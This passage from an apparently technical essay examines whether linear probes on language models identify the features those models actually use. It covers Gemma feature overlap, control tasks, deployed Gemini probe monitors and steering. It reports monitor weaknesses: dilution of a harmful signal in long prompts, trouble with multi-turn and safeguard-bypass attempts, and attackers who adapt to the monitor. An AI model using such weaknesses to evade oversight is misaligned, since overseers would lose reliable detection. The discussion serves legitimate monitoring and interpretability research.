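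One reason for the higher figure is that Palit and colleagues used the software *circuit-tracer*, whose graphs contain only active features (those with nonzero activation), while Tiwari and colleagues ranked all 16,384 features. Two lists drawn only from active features will share more by chance, so we cannot compare 12 percent directly with almost half.

The effects on the probe also differ. Removing shared features changed the truth probe's score by only 5 percent in the Gemma-2-9B experiment, compared with 24 percent for probe-only features. In Gemma-2-2B, removing shared features lowered the truth score by 93 percent, and it also had the larger effect for toxicity and reasoning. (For sentiment, the probe-only features mattered more.) Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

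- **Position in the ranking.** Only 12 of the top 100 features were shared in the Gemma-2-9B experiment, so a group of 16 shared features had to include some from further down. The probe-only group came from the top of the probe's list, so its features would usually affect the probe more. Palit and colleagues instead included every feature in their graphs, whether shared or probe-only.
- **Activity.** A feature can rank high in the Gemma-2-9B experiment while hardly ever being active, and removing it then has little effect on the probe. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the features that affected the probe most also changed the most answers. This is closer to what Palit and colleagues found for truth.
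- **Depth.** Tiwari and colleagues removed features from the same layer that the probe reads, so removing feature i changes the probe's score by exactly fᵢ(w·dᵢ). Palit and colleagues also removed features from earlier layers. In their toxicity graphs, two first-layer features that respond to insults and swear words were the best predictors of the probe's score. A feature that helps a model recognise a word can affect both a probe and the output many layers later.
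- **Number of features.** Palit and colleagues removed well over 100 shared features from a typical Gemma-2-2B prompt. The 5 percent figure comes from removing only 16.

An appendix in *Decodability is Not Causality* reports that removing 96 shared features lowered the "probe margin" from 2.28 to 0.10. This number is more likely to be M than the probe's score, because the same passage treats it as the model's confidence in its answer. If it were the probe's score, removing a larger group of shared features would nearly eliminate that score, which could narrow the disagreement further.

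The type of probe is a less likely explanation, because both studies used directions close to the difference between two averages. But using such similar directions may limit how far their results apply to other probes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions in three language models. For truthfulness, when both directions disturbed unrelated text equally, the one that best separated true from false answers was 21 to 64 percent as effective at changing the model's preferences as the difference between the averages. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective. Features chosen to match the most accurate truth probe might therefore have less influence on a model's output than the features in either preprint.

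### What the results mean for the overlap explanation

Both studies support the claim that the probe and the model share only some features. They also suggest a new reason why removing the features a probe highlights can have little effect. Some of the features closest to the probe's direction may be mostly inactive. In Gemma-2-9B, choosing features by their actual contribution to the probe's score had a much larger effect on the model's answers.

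The results give less support to the idea that probes are useful because of this overlap. In the toxicity experiment, more than half of the probe's score depended on features that made no difference to the next token. The probe could still help show whether the model had recognised an insult. Palit and colleagues give the example of a report that quotes a toxic message, where the next word might be "removed". Toxicity need not affect that word directly, but it might affect the model's answer if someone asked whether the message was offensive. The model may therefore use the probe-only features for something other than predicting the next token in these prompts.

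A probe can share features with a model that affect the model's answers and still predict those answers poorly. This happened in the truth experiment, where the probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but the model, instructed to deceive, said "True" to 89 percent of the statements in the run of 800 and was right only 40 percent of the time.

Neither study shows how much the shared features contribute to a probe's accuracy. Removing features could lower the scores of toxic and harmless sentences by the same amount, which would leave the probe just as good at telling them apart. Researchers could measure the contribution by refitting the probe without the shared features, as proposed earlier, using the model's answers to the 1,600 statements in the deception experiment.

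## Which explanations a probe can support

The statement that a probe helps explain a network can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. Someone who fits a truth probe to a language model might be making any of these four claims:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | Must the highlighted units be causally important? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | "This layer separates true statements from false ones." | Accuracy on new inputs, with controls for what the probe could learn by itself | No |
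| Prediction | "The probe's score tells us how the model will answer." | Agreement with the model's behaviour on new inputs, including unfamiliar kinds | No |
| Use | "The model works out its answer from whether the statement is true." | A change to this information, and to little else, that alters the answer as expected | The information must matter, but the model may not need any single unit |
| Steering | "Raising the truth score will change the answer." | The change itself, with a measure of its side effects | Changing them must have an effect, but removing them may not |

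The truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, whose features we compared with the model's in the last section, can serve as an example for all four.

### Presence and control tasks

A probe has its own weights, so it can learn information that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. Their control task uses arbitrary labels, like Antverg and Belinkov's later test for memorisation. Each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising them.

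The difference between the two accuracies indicates how much of the probe's success goes beyond memorisation. Hewitt and Liang call this difference selectivity, but it is unrelated to a unit's class selectivity.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
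| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real tags, but it was far better at memorising random ones. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 percent compared with 96.6), but the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags was larger on the second layer, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

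Later work questioned what the control measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a network with random weights, and accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially, so success on the control depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word one fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language, where "book" can be a noun or a verb. A small difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control is still a good reason to suspect memorisation, but its exact size is hard to interpret.

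Control tasks also fail to detect probes that rely on the format of the data. Suppose a researcher writes 90 percent of the false statements by inserting "not" into a true one, and no true statement contains "not". A probe that only detects "not" is right about every true statement and 90 percent of the false ones, or 95 percent overall if the two are equally common. Random tags would not expose this shortcut, because they have no connection with "not". The probe's accuracy would fall to 50 percent on a new test set where "not" appeared equally often in true and false statements, which would expose the shortcut.

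Very high scores do not rule out this kind of mistake. Researchers often report a probe's AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of probes that monitor language models, warns that a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may fail to identify malicious content.

The truth probe's AUC of 0.98 is strong evidence that layer 20 separates the true and false statements in the experiment, but the probe might partly detect which words usually occur together. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) therefore proposes three criteria besides accuracy for saying that a model has a belief. The probe's scores should be coherent (a statement and its negation should not both count as true) and uniform (the same direction should work across topics), and the model should use the information.

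Presence does not require any unit to be causally important. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, expresses the presence claim as the mutual information between a property Z and the activations h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty after seeing them. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so the activations carry at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about the property. If true and false statements are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits. This bound does not depend on what the later layers do with the activations.

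### Prediction and monitoring

According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), companies now deploy probes, which were previously a tool for analysis. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* lists studies that use them to detect high-stakes requests and signs that a model is exploiting flaws in its reward. A probe used as a monitor only has to give the right warning, so it can succeed without identifying how the model reaches its answers.

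*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in Gemini. A probe needs little extra computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. The best probes performed about as well as language models prompted to classify the same requests, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

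In a combined system, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe passed on 8 percent of requests, the combined system had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

The main difficulty was a change in the data. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the formula for the simplest linear probe suggests one reason. It averages a score over all n tokens in the prompt:

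score = (1/n) × (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ)

Suppose 20 consecutive tokens describe an attack and score 10 each, while every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average score is (200 − 80)/100 = 1.2, so the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is (200 − 9,980)/10,000, or about −0.98, and the probe misses the attack.

Kramár and colleagues avoided this dilution by using the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text. The probe they selected takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is not linear. These designs improved performance on long prompts, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle changes other than prompt length. Multi-turn conversations and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards remained difficult, and the new designs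 did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the monitor.

Other studies changed the data in different ways, with mixed results:

- **Different mathematics problems.** In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe fitted on the MATH dataset had an AUC of only 63.0 percent on GSM8K, another set of mathematics problems. (Chance is 50.) An "anchored" probe, which describes activations relative to those on a set of reference inputs, reached 75.3.
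- **Different safety datasets.** In the same work, the anchored probes had no advantage when the data changed between two collections of harmful and harmless text. They averaged 77.9, compared with 78.3 for standard probes.
- **New words and distractions.** *Legible Failures* (2026) studied errors in which a model mixes up which details in a prompt belong together. A probe fitted once and then left unchanged kept its advantage over the model's own confidence in all six models tested, whether the change was new vocabulary, new distracting text or more interference. The average advantage was 0.100, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.065 to 0.136.
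- **Different computing settings.** *Same Probe, Different Numbers* trained 768 probes and found that changes in batch size and numerical precision did them no harm when the input stayed the same.

Probes that read by-products the model doesn't use are probably less reliable than probes that read what it does use. A by-product may match the model's answer only because two properties of the inputs usually occur together. Suppose the model judges requests by their purpose, but most of the harmful ones in the training data contain hacker slang. A probe that detects slang will usually predict the model's judgements on similar data, but it will miss a harmful request written in formal English.

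A direction that a network doesn't use may still predict its answer on new data. The network's weights stay fixed when the data change, so if the unused direction holds a copy of the estimate behind the answer, that copy may remain accurate. A direction the network does use can also stop predicting the answer if the network relies on something else for the new inputs.

The monitoring results above do not settle whether the by-product argument is right, because averaging over a long prompt, for example, would dilute a signal the model uses as much as one it does not. A direct test would fit two probes that are equally accurate on the original data, one reading only directions that affect the model's answers and the other reading only directions that do not. If the argument is right, the second probe should lose more accuracy when the data change.

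Information can be present in a model without predicting its answers well, as the truth probe shows. Because the deceptive model was right only 40 percent of the time, even a perfect truth probe would have matched only 40 percent of its answers, and the reverse of the probe's predictions would have matched 60 percent. Always predicting "True" would have matched 89 percent. To predict the model's answers, a probe has to be trained on those answers rather than on whether the statements are true.

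### What it takes to show use

Even when a probe predicts well, its weights may not identify the units that matter. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle fitted two linear models to predict activity in a face-selective area of one person's brain from the same layer of AlexNet. One model could spread its weights over many units, while the other had to use a few positive weights. The two models predicted activity about equally well for 1,000 new images.

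The researchers then removed the 1 percent of AlexNet units with the largest weights in each model. The two sets of losses across the 1,000 ImageNet classes had a correlation of only 0.149. When the sparse model's top units were removed, several of the worst-hit classes, such as "trombone", had pictures that contained faces. For the other model, the worst-hit classes included "container ship" and "pole". Prince and colleagues use "Representation" with a capital R for information that a system uses, to distinguish it from information that is merely present.

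Philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse a similar distinction. Harding turns it into three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property on a particular input.

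As Millière and Buckner point out, standard probing provides evidence only for the first.

To test whether a system uses the information about a property, Harding proposes an intervention that makes every plausible probe for that property less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the system's output then gets worse, the system was using the information. The intervention has to work on every plausible probe because nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the property. The architecture narrows the set of plausible probes. If the later layers are linear, for example, only linear probes count.

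The requirement to leave other properties alone prevents false positives. In the sentence "The man with the children … at us", BERT should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If removing information about number makes the two equally likely, that suggests BERT uses this information only if the removal didn't also damage the information about which noun is the subject, since that damage could have the same effect.

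Testing whether a misrepresentation explains a mistake requires a different intervention. In one of Harding's made-up examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could change the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without disturbing other properties. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the misrepresentation helps explain its mistake.

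These criteria apply to a whole pattern of activations, so no single unit has to be important. Harding's test of use can still miss information if other parts of the network hold copies of it, as the untouched tokens in the counting transformer may have.

Not everyone accepts all three criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to one task makes the concept less general, and therefore less useful in explanations. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* calls redundant for its own purposes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a more permissive tradition in which representing something means carrying information about it, as a thermometer carries information about temperature. On that view, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation. Even with this broader meaning,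 an explanation of how a model computes its answer still needs evidence that the model uses the information.

Removing the truth probe's direction changed some of the model's answers, but the direction might only make the word "True" more likely. When the model is instructed to deceive, raising the truth score should make it say "False" more often if it works out whether a statement is true and then lies, but "True" more often if the direction only makes that word more likely.

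Gradients provide another kind of evidence about use. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how sensitive a language model's loss is to small changes in the directions that a probe reads. They compare the share of the squared gradient that falls within those directions with the share expected for random ones:

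engagement = log₂(observed share / expected share)

For example, 16 random directions out of 1,024 would capture 1/64 of the squared gradient on average. If a probe's 16 directions capture 1/16, which is four times as much, their engagement is log₂ 4 = 2. Wang and colleagues then subtract the engagement of a probe trained on a control task and call the result Concept Energy.

One study followed 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models. Decodability usually kept rising, but Concept Energy, which measures the effect of small changes on the average loss, often peaked and then fell, sometimes more than once. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when a model's predictions are most sensitive to a property. But because Concept Energy measures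 only how small changes affect the average loss, it cannot show that the model computes a particular answer from that property.

### Why used information is often decodable

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linear probes succeed because of how transformers are built. Some parts of a transformer read its activations linearly. These include the output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible token, and the part of an attention head that carries information from one token to another. The argument runs as follows:

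1. Suppose such a part reads a property from the activations h by computing w·h.
2. Whenever the property has the same value, w·h must be the same.
3. The activations on two such inputs can therefore differ only at right angles to w.
4. So the information that this part receives about the property always lies along w, whatever the context.
5. A linear probe with weights w can read the same information.

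For example, if the output layer reads "France" in this way, it has to use the same direction for "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Saurez and colleagues call the general result the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it applies only to "communicable" features, which by definition a linear reader can recover. The theorem adds that the relevant direction is the same in every context. The reason to expect linear decodability is that transformers contain linear readers.

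The argument shows that if a linear reader uses a property, a linear probe can decode it. The converse does not follow, because a probe can have weights that no part of the network uses, as the brightness probe in the two-unit layer did.

The definition of a communicable feature does not exclude such cases. For the output layer, it requires only that some weighted sum of the token scores would recover the feature, even if the model never computes that sum. Language models usually have many more tokens in their vocabulary than units in a layer, so weighted sums of the token scores can generally reproduce any weighted sum of the units. Almost any property that is exactly linear in the last layer would therefore qualify, even if it doesn't affect the answer.

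The argument also fails when later layers use a unit's activation nonlinearly. Suppose the activation x is −1, 0 or 1, and the next layers compute whether x is zero. No linear probe on x can separate 0 from both −1 and 1, but a small nonlinear network can. One of its units responds when x is positive and another responds when x is negative, so x is zero when neither responds.

Saurez and colleagues found a similar case in a small transformer that they trained to divide numbers modulo 97. They replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In one run, the model was right on about 95 percent of the validation problems, while a linear probe on the same activations was right on about 20 percent. In other runs, the activations formed a circular pattern and the linear probe succeeded. The model could therefore learn a linearly decodable solution, but with a nonlinear output layer it did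 not have to.

Ordinary transformers also have components that read activations nonlinearly. An attention head determines which tokens to read from by multiplying activations from different tokens, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used in this way may fall outside their theorem. Many transformers also normalise the activations before reading them, which the theorem's assumptions don't cover. A model may therefore use a property even when a linear probe fails to detect it.

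For the truth probe, the argument justifies looking for a linear direction, but it doesn't justify concluding that the model uses the direction the probe found.

### Steering

Showing that a change in some activity will change a model's answer requires making that change. *Legible Failures* did this with a probe that read an answer from the model's activations. The method shifted the activations towards the probe's answer only when it differed from the model's answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, on 1,200 problems with six possible answers each, and the method did not need the correct answers.

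A probe's accuracy alone does not guarantee that acting on its output will improve results. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* cites a case in which interventions triggered by a monitor with an AUC of 0.94 could reduce a system's success. A correction can make right answers wrong as well as fix wrong ones, so *Legible Failures* counted both outcomes.

Units can be useful for steering even if removing them does nothing. For example, each of the two redundant bird units was sufficient for the answer, so neither was necessary. Successful steering also doesn't show how the model normally computes its answer, as Antverg and Belinkov illustrated with large pushes.

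The truth probe's ablation tests the effect of removing the direction, but not of strengthening it. To support a claim that the direction can steer the model's answers, researchers would have to raise and lower the truth score by amounts that occur naturally, count how many answers change as intended, and check for damage to unrelated text. The best direction for steering may also differ from the one that classifies most accurately, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness.
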